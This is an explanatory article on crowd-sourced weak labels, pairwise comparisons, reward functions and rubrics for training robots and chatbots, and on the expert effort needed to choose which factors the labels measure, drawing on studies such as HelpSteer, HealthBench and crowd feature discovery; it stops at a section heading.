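# Crowd-sourced weak labels for training AI systems, and the expertise needed to choose what they measure

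## What weak labels and factors are

A weak label is a quick judgement about a piece of training data. It carries less information than a full annotation and may be wrong. Almost anyone can give one, so developers of AI systems can collect them in bulk from crowd workers, who do short tasks through an online platform and have no expertise in the subject. But someone first has to decide what the labels should measure, and that may call for an expert with trained knowledge of the subject or the system. Whether weak labels save expert effort or only move it depends on how much work this decision takes compared with other ways of training a system.

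### One pair of pictures

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (Lee et al., 2020) includes two pictures of a robot at a door, with three questions about them. Which picture shows the door open wider? Which has brighter lighting? In which is the robot closer to the door?

Someone who has never worked with a robot can answer all three questions at a glance. Each answer is a weak label that gives only the order of the two pictures. If a worker picks the left-hand door as the one open wider, the label doesn't show whether that door is open 20 degrees or 70.

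Each question is about one factor, which is a property in which examples differ and which a label can be about. Here the factors are door angle, lighting and the robot's distance from the door. A question that asks which of two examples has more of one factor is a pairwise comparison. The idea behind the word "factor" is a simple story about where data come from, which Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tell in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*: first the world (or a simulator) settles the value of each factor, and then those values together produce the picture. Suppose there are $K$ factors, and write $f_k(s)$ for the value of factor $k$ in picture $s$. A comparison of pictures $s_1$ and $s_2$ on that factor gives a single binary digit:

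$$y_k = 1 \text{ if } f_k(s_1) < f_k(s_2), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

So a worker who answers $K$ questions about one pair of pictures supplies $K$ digits, and nobody has to know the actual values $f_k$.

Most factors don't matter for most tasks. If a robot has to learn to open a door to whatever angle its user requests, door angle matters and lighting doesn't. The relevant factors are those that matter for the tasks the system is meant to do, and in Lee and colleagues' set-up the user has to name them as well as supply the labels. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to push a blue object to a target position while two other objects lie in the way and the lighting changes between attempts. That scene has nine factors: two coordinates for the robot's hand, two for each of the three objects, and the light. Only the blue object's two coordinates are relevant. The door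 tasks in the same experiments had fewer factors, with door angle alone in the basic version and door angle plus lighting in the harder one.

Even irrelevant lighting can mislead a system that learns from raw pixels. A brighter room changes nearly every pixel in the picture while the door stays where it was, and the system can mistake that change for a movement of the door. Lee and colleagues address this with a disentangled representation, an internal encoding in which each number represents one factor and is unaffected by the others. Shu and colleagues break this into two checks. Suppose an encoding of simple shapes has one number for size. The first check is that the shape's size never changes when that number is fixed and the others vary. The second is that only the size changes when that number alone varies.

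Training on labels of this kind is called weak supervision. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) contrasts it with strong supervision, in which every example has a true and complete label. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) divides weak supervision into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate supervision, and the door labels can be all three at once. They are inexact by design, since they give an order where a full annotation would give an angle. They are inaccurate whenever a worker clicks on the wrong picture; the share of labels that are wrong is called label noise. They are nearly always incomplete, because 512 pictures make 130,816 possible pairs for every factor and labeling all of them would be too expensive.

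Comparisons are attractive because people find them easier than measurements. Shu and colleagues point out that you can judge which of two objects is bigger without a ruler. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama similarly argue that doctors have trouble giving the exact probability that a patient has a disease, and disagree with each other when they try, but can more easily estimate the difference between two patients' risks. Both arguments appeal to common sense and are plausible. The medical case also shows that a weak label need not come from an unskilled person. It takes a doctor to compare the two patients, but the label is still weak because it doesn't give either patient's actual risk.

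### Demonstrations and reward functions

The two established ways of teaching a robot to open a door ask a good deal more of the people involved.

One way to teach a system a task is to give it demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done well that the system learns to imitate. For a robot, a person often records these by steering the machine through the task by remote control. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) had people steer a humanoid robot through real doors with a virtual-reality headset and two hand controllers. They wanted a human baseline for their automated system, but operators use the same sort of equipment to record demonstrations. Operators with more than three months of full-time experience succeeded 80% of the time, and those with less than a day's experience succeeded 60% of the time.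 Both groups often misjudged the force of the spring-loaded handle or failed to follow the arc of the door as it swung. Failed attempts are poor examples to imitate, so a team that wants demonstrations of this task needs skilled operators or has to throw away many recordings.

The other way is to write a reward function, a rule or model that scores behaviour. The system then learns, by trial and error, to behave in ways that score highly. *REvolve* (2024) gives a compact example for a simulated hand that has to open a door:

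$$R = -0.1\,d \;-\; 0.1\,(\theta - 1.57)^2 \;-\; 10^{-5}\sum v^2 \;+\; \text{bonus}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the palm to the handle, $\theta$ is the angle of the door in radians (1.57 is a right angle), and each $v$ is the speed of a joint. The first term rewards moving the hand towards the handle, the second rewards moving the door towards fully open, and the third discourages jerky movement. The bonus is 2 points once the door is past 0.2 radians, 8 past 1.0, and 10 past 1.35, where the attempt counts as a success.

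People had to choose each of those numbers as part of reward specification, the work of writing and tuning a reward function or the criteria it applies. This work grows quickly with the difficulty of the robot. The reward that Xue and colleagues wrote for the first phase of their humanoid's training has 33 weighted terms spread over six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it. The penalty for an attempt that ends early is 1,000 points, while the weight on joint acceleration is one hundred-thousandth. Some terms reverse between stages. The robot earns points for turning the handle during the opening stage, then for letting it go back in the next stage. Xue and colleagues list reducing the dependence on this kind of engineering as a direction for future work.

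A demonstration gives the robot an example of success, and a reward function scores each outcome, so both specify what the robot should do. The door comparisons only record which door is open wider, not whether a door should be open. In Lee and colleagues' method, the user supplies the goal separately, after training, by giving the robot a picture of the door at the desired angle.

### The same distinctions for chatbots

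People who train chatbots rely heavily on preference labels. These are similar to pairwise comparisons, but the labeler judges which of two outputs is better overall, with no factor named. The labeler has to notice the differences between the outputs and decide how much each one counts, but the label records only the verdict.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains such labels for more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no neutral option. The guidelines also had annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5, before comparing the two, on five axes: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, how simple or complex the language is, how brief or wordy it is, and overall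 helpfulness. The first four are per-factor ratings, while the fifth combines everything into one judgment and so is closer to a preference label given to a single answer.

The difference shows when an annotator prefers an answer that is both more accurate and longer. The preference label alone doesn't show whether the annotator chose it for its accuracy or its length. The per-factor ratings at least record where the two answers differ. They are also partly neutral, like the door labels. Neither end of the scale from brief to wordy is the good one, since a wordy reply may suit a student and annoy an engineer.

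A further step is the rubric, a written list of separately checkable criteria for judging an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how a rubric becomes a reward. For a prompt $x$ the rubric has criteria $c_1$ to $c_K$. A judge gives the answer $y$ a score $s(c_k, x, y)$ on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

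$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y).$$

In a cost comparison, an hour an expert spends writing a rubric could count as either choosing factors or specifying a reward. The criteria look a lot like factors, and choosing them takes much the same thinking as deciding to ask about door angle. But the weights $w_k$ turn the criteria into a reward function, so writing a rubric is also a form of reward specification.

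Robot researchers now also use both sorts of question. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to predict preference labels, in this case which of two recorded attempts better satisfies an instruction. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes Freeform Preference Learning, in which people compare attempts under a criterion stated in ordinary language. It also covers methods that get their comparisons from an AI model that can interpret images. Labels that come from a model instead of a person are called synthetic labels.

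### Answering the questions and choosing them

Weak labels split the human work into two jobs with very different demands. One is answering the questions, which grows with the amount of data but can be shared among many people. How much training this job takes depends on the factor. Lee and colleagues write that it "does not require expertise", which is hard to dispute for the door. The claim holds less well for chatbots. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required a relevant degree from the annotators who judged answers on science and mathematics, and software engineering experience from those who judged code, because only someone who knows the subject can see whether such an answer is correct.

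The other job is deciding which questions to ask. This comes before any labelling, so a mistake here affects every label. If the list leaves out door angle, the labels won't record it, however carefully people answer the questions about lighting. Whoever writes the list needs some idea of which tasks the system will face later and which differences between examples matter for those tasks.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that choosing the relevant factors "may require expertise", but they expect it to take "substantially less expert effort than demonstrations or reward specification". We can infer their reasons from the rest of the paper. Demonstrations generally need an expert to be present, and reward functions must be laboriously defined and tuned for each task the user cares about, whereas a user can name "door angle" in a few seconds and cover every angle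 the robot might have to reach.

The paper did not measure whether this expectation holds. Lee and colleagues report no hours for choosing factors, or for recording demonstrations or writing rewards for the same tasks. They also did not run a crowd study. They generated their simulated pictures from known factor values, which already contain the answer to every comparison, and a human labelled the block positions in 1,285 pictures of a real robot with five blocks. Choosing the factors was also about as easy as it could be, because they had added the extra objects, changing light and changing colours to the simulated scenes themselves and knew what varied before they listed any factors. Someone choosing factors for a kitchen or a set of chatbot answers starts without that knowledge.

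NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published its referees' reviews with the paper (2020). One referee called the need for the user to define the questions the main weakness, but found it "reasonable" to argue that this is easier than writing a reward function for each of many tasks. Another had to search the appendix to learn how the authors had picked the factors. A third asked whether the good results came from the disentangled representation or from the user's having told the system which factors matter. If the second explanation is right, the expert's choice of factors contributed more to the results than the thousands of weak labels did.

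The claim that choosing factors takes substantially less effort is easier to support when the comparison is with writing a reward function than when it is with giving demonstrations. Anyone who writes a reward function by hand has to choose factors as part of the work. The four-part reward for the simulated hand, for example, requires choosing palm distance, door angle and joint speed, and then setting weights and thresholds. If the same factors would serve for weak labels, choosing them must take less effort than writing the whole reward, though the saving may not be "substantial". This argument doesn't apply to demonstrations. A person can open a door without being able to list what matters about it, so an expert might find it quicker to show a robot the task a few dozen times than to work out the right questions.

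## Choosing the factors and turning them into questions

Before crowd workers can start, someone has to list the factors that vary in the data and mark the ones that matter for the system's tasks. They then have to check that people can see each marked factor and rank examples by it, and write a question that a layperson will answer the way an expert would. The difficulty depends heavily on the data. The list can fit on one line for a simulated robot, but for medical advice it has taken hundreds of physicians.

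### Four steps on a pushing task

The appendix to *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* lists the factors for twelve simulated tasks. For pushing a blue object among two others under steady lighting, the list has eight factors apart from the light: two coordinates each for the robot's hand, the blue object and the two other objects. For the lifting tasks, which use the same robot, Lee and colleagues listed height and one horizontal coordinate instead.

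The second step is to mark the relevant factors, which here are only the blue object's two coordinates. The hand is the tricky case. The robot can't push anything without moving its hand, so the hand's position seems to matter. But users of this robot will only ever request a place for the blue object. If we number the factors from 1 to 8 in the order above, the marked subset is $\mathcal{I} = \{3, 4\}$. The user shows the robot a goal picture $g$, and the robot has to reach a state $s$ that makes the distance

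$$d\big(f_{\mathcal{I}}(s),\, f_{\mathcal{I}}(g)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $f_{\mathcal{I}}$ keeps the marked factors and ignores the rest. If the user had marked the hand as well, the robot would also try to copy the position of the hand in the goal picture, which nobody asked for.

Marking factors also reduces the number of labels needed. The robots learned well without labels for irrelevant factors such as hand position and lighting, so workers could answer two questions instead of eight about each pair of pictures. The first list therefore doesn't have to be complete, as long as it includes everything that matters. For the basic door task, Lee and colleagues listed only door angle, although hand position also varied between pictures. A list can still leave out a factor that matters or include a spurious one, and Lee and colleagues expect the second mistake to do more harm.

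The third step is to check that people can see a factor and put examples in order by it. Lee and colleagues had trouble with visibility when they moved to a real robot, because the arm often hid the blocks from the camera, and people can't compare the positions of blocks they can't see. They added a second camera in a different place and gave the system both views. People may also be able to see a factor but not order examples by it. In some of the lifting tasks, for example, one factor is the colour of the table, which has five possible values. A simulator can presumably number the colours and compare the numbers, but a person can't say which of two tables has "more colour". A project with human workers would have to ask something else, such as whether the tables are the same colour, or drop the factor.

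The last step is to word the questions. A crowd worker can't tell which blue block has the larger x-coordinate without knowing where the x-axis points. But "In which picture is the blue block further to the right?" should get the same answer from anyone, as long as the camera didn't move between pictures.

Less tangible factors need definitions. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, collected recordings of real robots and had people mark where the robot stopped making progress on its task or lost progress it had already made. People could easily disagree about whether a robot that reaches for a cup and misses has lost progress. Under the paper's rules, a missed grasp counts as a loss only if the robot already had hold of the object. Waiting doesn't count as a stall if the task requires it. A robot that starts moving again doesn't count as recovered until it has regained the progress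 it lost. With these rules, annotators mostly need to see where the cup is and don't have to judge how well the robot is doing.

Ten people labelled 8,146 of the recordings under these rules, one person to each recording, and an AI model labelled them separately. The person and the model chose the same main category for 87.56% of recordings. This agreement is only indirect evidence that the rules are clear, since it compares people with a model, not laypeople with experts. Reviewers then looked at 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete labels. They sided with the human label in 1,079 cases and couldn't resolve 14.

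### Four kinds of expertise

Lee and colleagues write that choosing factors "may require expertise", but they don't say what the expert has to know. Other projects suggest that it takes knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how the system fails, skill in measurement, and the authority to say what is valued. Different people can provide these.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots handle medical conversations, relied on **knowledge of the subject** more than any other project here. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. Each criterion describes one thing that a reply might do and carries a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). One might be that the reply tells the user to seek urgent care when the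 symptoms call for it. A layperson could check whether a reply contains that advice, but it takes medical training to know that the advice belongs there.

Most of these criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses part of HealthBench to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria in that study, physicians wrote 85% for one specific conversation, and the rest came from a shared set. About 30% describe something the reply should avoid. The robot's user names two factors, the blue object's coordinates, only once, and they apply to every picture of that scene. HealthBench's physicians had to start again with each conversation, so their work grew with the amount of data. Lee and colleagues' expectation that choosing factors takes little expert effort is based on cases like the robot's and may not hold for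 cases like HealthBench's.

Physicians also have to decide how many criteria to list. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a test for Chinese medical chatbots, reports a pilot in which lists with too few criteria missed the core of a case and lists with too many shifted the evaluation toward minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30. The physicians relied more on criteria shared by all cases for simple cases and wrote more case-specific criteria for complex ones.

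Experts don't always agree on what belongs on the list either. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) describes a procedure that allows for disagreement, in which three experts independently vote to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion stays if at least two experts vote to keep it, and overlapping criteria are then merged.

**Knowledge of how the system fails.** A physician may know what good advice looks like without knowing what a particular chatbot tends to get wrong. A team can choose factors from a system's mistakes, as NVIDIA researchers did for *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They first trained a model on Open Assistant, an older public dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers for quality, creativity and humour. The model's answers were mostly helpful, but some were factually wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too long.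 The researchers' four factors match those faults: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They left out creativity and humour, which can help with a story but get in the way in a formal business setting.

The researchers chose the factors themselves, with some help from earlier studies of what makes a good summary or long answer. To do this, they needed a trained model whose mistakes they could examine. About 200 contractors in the United States then applied the factors. They had to show they were proficient in English, take a training course and rate 35 sample answers as a test.

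Wang and colleagues report that the four factors together account for 73% of the variance in how helpful annotators found the answers. This figure may overstate how well the list captures helpfulness, because the same annotator gave all the ratings for an answer, and someone who liked an answer overall may have rated it higher on everything. The figure also doesn't show which factors the list left out.

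Knowledge of a system's faults goes out of date as the system improves. For the next version of the dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of answers that mostly came from newer models. Those answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. The correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 for coherence and from 0.26 to 0.06 for verbosity, but rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for correctness. When nearly every answer is coherent, coherence does little to separate good answers from bad ones, so a team choosing its factors from scratch in 2024 might have left it out.

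**Skill in measurement.** HelpSteer2 also shows how a sensible factor can turn into a poor question. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives a score of $i$ and another gives $j$ to the same answer, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

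In the first round, kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. This was partly because the guidelines didn't specify whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, or how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. After Wang and colleagues clarified such cases and made several other changes, kappa rose to 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.387 for coherence.

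It's hard to know how much of this improvement came from better wording. The researchers also collected up to five ratings for each answer and kept the three that agreed most, and the company that supplied the annotators removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. Both changes would raise kappa even if the questions stayed the same. Together, the researchers and the company discarded about half of the annotations. The low kappa for coherence may also partly reflect the answers themselves, since kappa tends to be low when almost every answer is coherent.

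Better wording doesn't help when workers don't know enough to answer a question. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no expertise in programming, so the researchers used simple filters to remove prompts that contained code.

Narrow questions seem to give more repeatable answers than broad ones. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares scoring simulated medical consultations with items written for the specific case and with general ratings that suit any case. In ten scenarios, a second actor played the same patient, so the researchers could check whether physicians and two AI systems ranked in the same order both times. Agreement was 0.915 for the total score on the case-specific items, where 1 means an identical order, and the general ratings were more variable. The sample is small, however, and agreement was much lower for some of the case-specific categories,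 down to 0.545.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt that gives an AI model a short checklist for criteria of this kind. The advice would suit a person equally well. Each criterion should have a yes-or-no answer, measure exactly one thing, overlap with no other criterion and fit the particular case. "Medically accurate" fails because it is too generic, and "accurate and complete" fails because it measures two things. But fitting criteria to the particular case means that someone has to write new ones for every case. A team may therefore have to choose between questions that laypeople answer consistently and a list that an expert can write once.

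**Authority to say what is valued.** Some choices about what to measure are value judgments rather than questions of knowledge. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) covers a further round of the NVIDIA project, in which annotators explained in writing why they preferred one answer to another. Of these explanations, 90.1% mentioned factors close to those on the HelpSteer list, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned how closely an answer echoed the user. The researchers had told annotators to focus on substance, and they take these figures as a sign that their guidance worked. Because of that guidance, the figures can't also be independent evidence that the list captures what people care about. The researchers had decided that substance should count for more than friendliness, and the maker of a companion chatbot could reasonably decide otherwise.

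Who has the authority to choose the factors matters more when the factors describe people. Lee and colleagues suggest that their method could make a system ignore age, race or gender, so that it treats people equally. Expertise in robotics doesn't qualify anyone to decide which of these a system should ignore, or when. ClinConsensus includes criteria on fairness and on compliance with local regulations. A physician can write down the criterion on regulations, but its authority comes from whoever made the regulations.

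### Revising the list after seeing outputs

Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often can't finish a list of criteria before labelling starts, although all four steps suggest that an expert can. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for checking a language model's outputs, and noticed what they call criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so it's doubtful that anyone could have written them in advance.

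Several of the projects above followed this pattern. NVIDIA's researchers chose their factors after reading a model's answers, and they were still clarifying definitions while annotators worked on the second dataset. The ClinConsensus team needed a pilot to find the right number of criteria. Lee and colleagues, however, could settle their list in advance because they had built the scenes themselves. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira studied language models, and a factor as concrete as door angle probably drifts much less than one like helpfulness.

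An expert should treat the first list of factors as a draft, label a small batch, and revise the questions that cause trouble before paying for labels in bulk. Adding a factor later leaves the old answers intact, and workers only have to answer one more question about each pair. Redefining a factor invalidates the old answers to that question but no others. With preference labels, if an expert decides halfway through that length should count for less, any of the earlier verdicts might have been different, and the expert can't tell from the labels which ones. Naming the factors takes work at the start, but it limits how many labels a later change can invalidate.

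A pilot may not be enough if the system keeps changing, because new outputs can require new criteria. Chen and colleagues describe RubricsTree, in which a physician-led panel keeps refining a set of yes-or-no criteria as clinical understanding deepens. They also cover methods that use AI models to make such revisions. Where experts do the revising, they must keep spending time on it, so an estimate that counts only the hours spent on the first list will be too low.

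### What simpler questions save and what they lose

Once the expert has chosen a factor, they can ask workers to give a number, compare two examples, choose a category or mark a place in a video. Comparisons can require many more judgments than ratings, because $n$ answers make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Each prompt in the first HelpSteer dataset had four answers, which would have made six pairs to compare but only four answers to rate, so the researchers chose separate ratings. For the second dataset, they used two answers per prompt and had annotators rate them one after the other, because seeing both seemed to make the scores better calibrated.

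Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, timed some of the alternatives for labelling how far a robot has got with a long task, such as assembling a model airplane. Twelve annotators labelled 100 recordings in four ways, and two reviewers checked each annotation.

| What annotators did | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored progress with numbers | 2.6 | 76% | Why progress rose or fell |
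| Marked where each subtask ended | 1.1 | 96% | Failures within an unfinished subtask |
| Marked stretches of clumsy or failed action | 1.4 | 90% | Which subtasks were already complete |
| Marked both | 1.5 | 90% | How much progress each moment represents |

At these rates, a five-minute recording takes 13 minutes to score with numbers and 7.5 minutes to label with both kinds of mark. The acceptance figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because an annotation was acceptable if it followed the instructions, and two annotators could both follow them and still give different labels. Instructions that require less of annotators are also easier to follow.

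In one example from the airplane task, the robot has finished six of nine subtasks when the screw it is inserting slips out. If annotators mark only the ends of subtasks, the labels don't record this failure. If they mark only clumsy and failed action, progress drops to zero, even though six subtasks are still finished. If they mark both, progress drops only to the start of the seventh subtask. When nothing goes wrong, marking only the ends of subtasks can work as well as marking both.

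Training still requires numbers, however, and under the new system it is the researchers who have to supply them. Cao and colleagues calculate progress on the whole task as

$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of subtasks, $k$ is the number already complete and $p$ is progress on the current one, from 0 to 1. The formula gives every subtask an equal share, and the user decides what the subtasks are and in what order they should come. The marks don't directly give a value for $p$. To find one for the screw, the researchers studied more than 20 trials, including failures they had caused on purpose. The latest failures came just before 95% progress, and the fastest attempt took about 9 seconds to get that far. So when an attempt fails after 8.33 seconds, progress on the subtask climbs to

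$$p = 0.95 \times \frac{8.33}{9} \approx 0.88$$

and then drops to zero until the robot begins to recover. The researchers also decided that normal action should advance progress 20 times as fast as clumsy action. Annotators saved about 40% of their time compared with numerical scoring, but the table doesn't include the hours that the researchers spent on these choices.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simplified the question further. Annotators watched a stretch of video and said whether the robot was progressing, stagnant or regressing. In a study with five annotators, one person could label 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking the boundaries between subtasks.

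This appears to conflict with Grana, where marking the ends of subtasks was the fastest method. The tasks may explain the difference. Mao and colleagues studied a robot folding towels, and it is harder to say exactly when a towel has become flat than when a wing is in place. Their recordings lasted 74 seconds on average. If each sample was one recording, judging the quality of the action took about as long in both studies, at about 1.6 minutes per minute of video for the three-way labels and 1.4 for marking clumsy and failed action in Grana. On the same assumption, marking boundaries took 3.9 minutes per minute of video, compared with 1.1 in Grana. A team therefore can't assume that the fastest question to answer for one task will be the fastest for the next.

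Three-way labels don't record the size of a change, so a small slip and the loss of an entire fold both count as regressing. Mao and colleagues rebuild a progress curve by adding up the labels and setting the end of a successful attempt to 100%. Cao and colleagues object that when a robot drops a screw, a curve built from small steps falls only gradually and stays close to where it was before the failure. Mao and colleagues also say that different annotators give consistent labels, but their comparison of the two methods measured speed, not agreement.

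The largest savings come from image segmentation, in which a system learns to assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Full annotation requires an exact outline of everything in the picture. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (Das, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) compared such outlines with three simpler kinds of mark on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 2,975 training images. Accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, averaged over 19 classes.

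| Mark | Minutes per image | Hours for all images | Accuracy | What the mark leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per class | 0.75 | 37 | 58.5 | Size and shape |
| Scribble | 2.2 | 109 | 71.5 | Edges |
| Rough outline | 7 | 347 | 69.9 | Exact edges and some small objects |
| Full outline | 90 | 4,463 | 76.0 | |

Scribbles gave 94% of the accuracy of full outlines in about 2% of the labelling time. In the same 109 hours, annotators could have drawn full outlines for only about 73 images. Scribbles also did better than rough outlines, which take three times as long. Das and colleagues attribute this to Segment Anything, an existing model that can expand a few marks into an object's outline. Its outlines from scribbles were better than the rough ones people had drawn by hand.

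The times behind these savings come from earlier studies. A computer chose the points at random, so the experiment didn't test where people would click. Segment Anything itself learned from a huge number of annotated outlines, so the method relies on detailed labelling that others have already done. The method also needed careful engineering. When the researchers simply fed the scribbles to Segment Anything and trained on the results, accuracy fell to 24.2. Training on the scribbles without Segment Anything gave 62.6, which is a better guide to what a team could expect in a field that has no comparable model.

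## Getting factors from crowds and language models instead of experts

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried having crowd workers or language models choose the factors instead. Crowds are good at listing how examples differ if they see the right examples side by side. Deciding which of those differences matter has been harder to delegate, especially for chatbots.

### Asking a crowd what differs

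Having workers tag examples one at a time is the obvious method, and it works badly. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) had 10 workers tag 10 video clips of American Sign Language, all showing the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The workers produced 33 tags, mostly about his hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing. Every tag fitted all 10 clips, so none distinguished one sign from another.

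Their alternative resembles the children's puzzle of finding the odd one out. It looks for factors that an example either has or lacks, and it works as follows:

1. A worker sees three examples and names something that two of them share and the third lacks, such as "uses both hands".
2. Other workers check all the examples for that factor. Five people label each one, and the majority decides.
3. The program sets aside every triple that a known factor already splits two against one. It picks the next triple at random from those that remain and goes back to the first step.
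4. The process ends when no triples remain.

The third step keeps workers from repeating the same answer. In a set of faces that is half men and half women, three quarters of random triples contain both sexes, and people tend to notice that first. With random triples of the sign-language clips, 60% of the answers were about whether the man used one hand or two. Once the program has labels for "male" and "female", it shows only three men or three women, so workers have to find something else, such as a beard or glasses.

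Zou and colleagues worked out how many questions the adaptive method needs when the factors form a binary hierarchy, in which each group splits into two narrower ones. For example, natural things might split into plants and animals, and animals into birds and fish. The method finds all $M$ factors in $M$ questions. Some factor always separates two of any three examples from the third, so the worker always has an answer. The program only asks about triples that no known factor splits, so each answer gives a new factor.

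Now suppose that someone chooses all the triples in advance. The hardest factor to find is one at the bottom of the hierarchy that only two examples share, say two birds. A triple can reveal it only if it contains both birds. With $N = M + 2$ examples, the probability that a random triple does so is

$$\frac{N-2}{\binom{N}{3}} = \frac{6}{N(N-1)} < \frac{6}{M^2}.$$

An even chance of finding every factor therefore requires at least $M^2/12$ questions. The minimum rises to $M^3/24$ if workers always name the broadest factor that fits. Shown two birds and a pen, they would say "natural" rather than "bird". They would say "bird" only if the third example came from the group closest to the birds, and at most two triples in the whole collection meet that condition. For 100 factors, the method takes 100 adaptive questions, compared with at least 833 fixed ones if workers give specific answers and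 at least 41,667 if they give broad ones.

These figures exclude the labels in the second step, which any method needs if every example is to be labeled for every factor. Labeling 102 examples for 100 factors takes 10,200 labels, or 51,000 if five people label each example for each factor. But workers who labeled in batches took less than a second per label.

Real data rarely form a neat hierarchy, so Zou and colleagues also tried the method on three collections of 100 items through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for short tasks. They stopped after 35 questions and counted the useful factors. A useful factor had to split the collection into two groups, each with at least 10% of the items, and differ from every other counted factor on at least 10% of the items. The table gives averages over two runs.

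| Method | Sign-language clips | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, chosen adaptively | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Triples, chosen at random | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Pairs, chosen adaptively | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tags for single items | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Pairs did poorly because a few factors were soon enough to tell every pair apart, which left the program with nothing to ask.

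The adaptive method clearly gets more factors from a crowd, but the experiment didn't test whether those factors help with any task. The procedure doesn't take into account what the data are for. If workers used it on pictures of the robot at the door, it would collect both "the door is open" and "the room is bright", and someone would still have to say that only the door matters. It also can't find a factor that laypeople don't notice, such as a faint sign of disease on a scan.

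### Tying the factors to a purpose

Cheng and Bernstein (2015) addressed the problem of relevance with a system called Flock. As Zou and colleagues describe it, Flock shows workers one example that belongs to a category and one that doesn't, and asks what distinguishes them. Software then groups similar suggestions. Because the examples differ in category, workers are more likely to name something that helps predict it. On six prediction tasks, including spotting deception, classifiers built on the crowd's suggestions beat both the crowd's direct guesses and standard automatic features by more than 10%. But someone must first choose the category and sort some examples into it. Flock also picks its pairs at random, so it can take many comparisons to reach finer distinctions.

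In *Crowd ideation of supervised learning problems*, Bagrow (2018) let the crowd choose what to predict as well as the factors. Fifty workers each received $3 to invent a prediction problem about people, with one target question and four input questions whose answers should help predict the target. One worker proposed predicting whether someone has a good doctor from how often they see a doctor, how many physicals they have had in the past year, their weight and whether they have high blood pressure.

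Other workers then rated the problems, some by comparing pairs and saying which was more important, and others by estimating how many people would answer "true" to the target question. Bagrow collected about 200 sets of answers for each of the ten problems rated most important, and for each of five whose target answers the workers expected to split most evenly. A standard learning algorithm predicted clearly better than chance on at least two of the ten important problems and on four of the other five. It did poorly on many of the important problems because nearly everyone gave the same answer to the target question, which left little to predict. Workers could recognise important questions, but a system couldn't necessarily learn from them. Asking workers how they expected other people to answer was a cheap way to find problems that were learnable.

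Some proposals were also of little use because simple arithmetic on their factors would almost give the answer. One worker wanted to predict annual income from whether a person has a job, their hourly pay, their hours per week and their weeks worked per year.

Bagrow also tested how much the instructions influence what a crowd proposes. New workers saw either no example or one example of a target question. With no example, 25% of the questions they wrote had numerical answers. When the example was about life savings, 60% did. Both examples he tried also led workers to propose more problems about personal characteristics and fewer about politics. So whoever writes the instructions still shapes the list, perhaps unintentionally.

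Crowds have a better claim to choose the factors when these are value judgments, because the question is what people want. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those with broad support. The researchers still had to merge overlapping statements and reword them for training. A public vote can give a principle legitimacy, but it can't supply the medical knowledge that physicians put into HealthBench's criteria.

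### Letting a language model choose what a robot looks at

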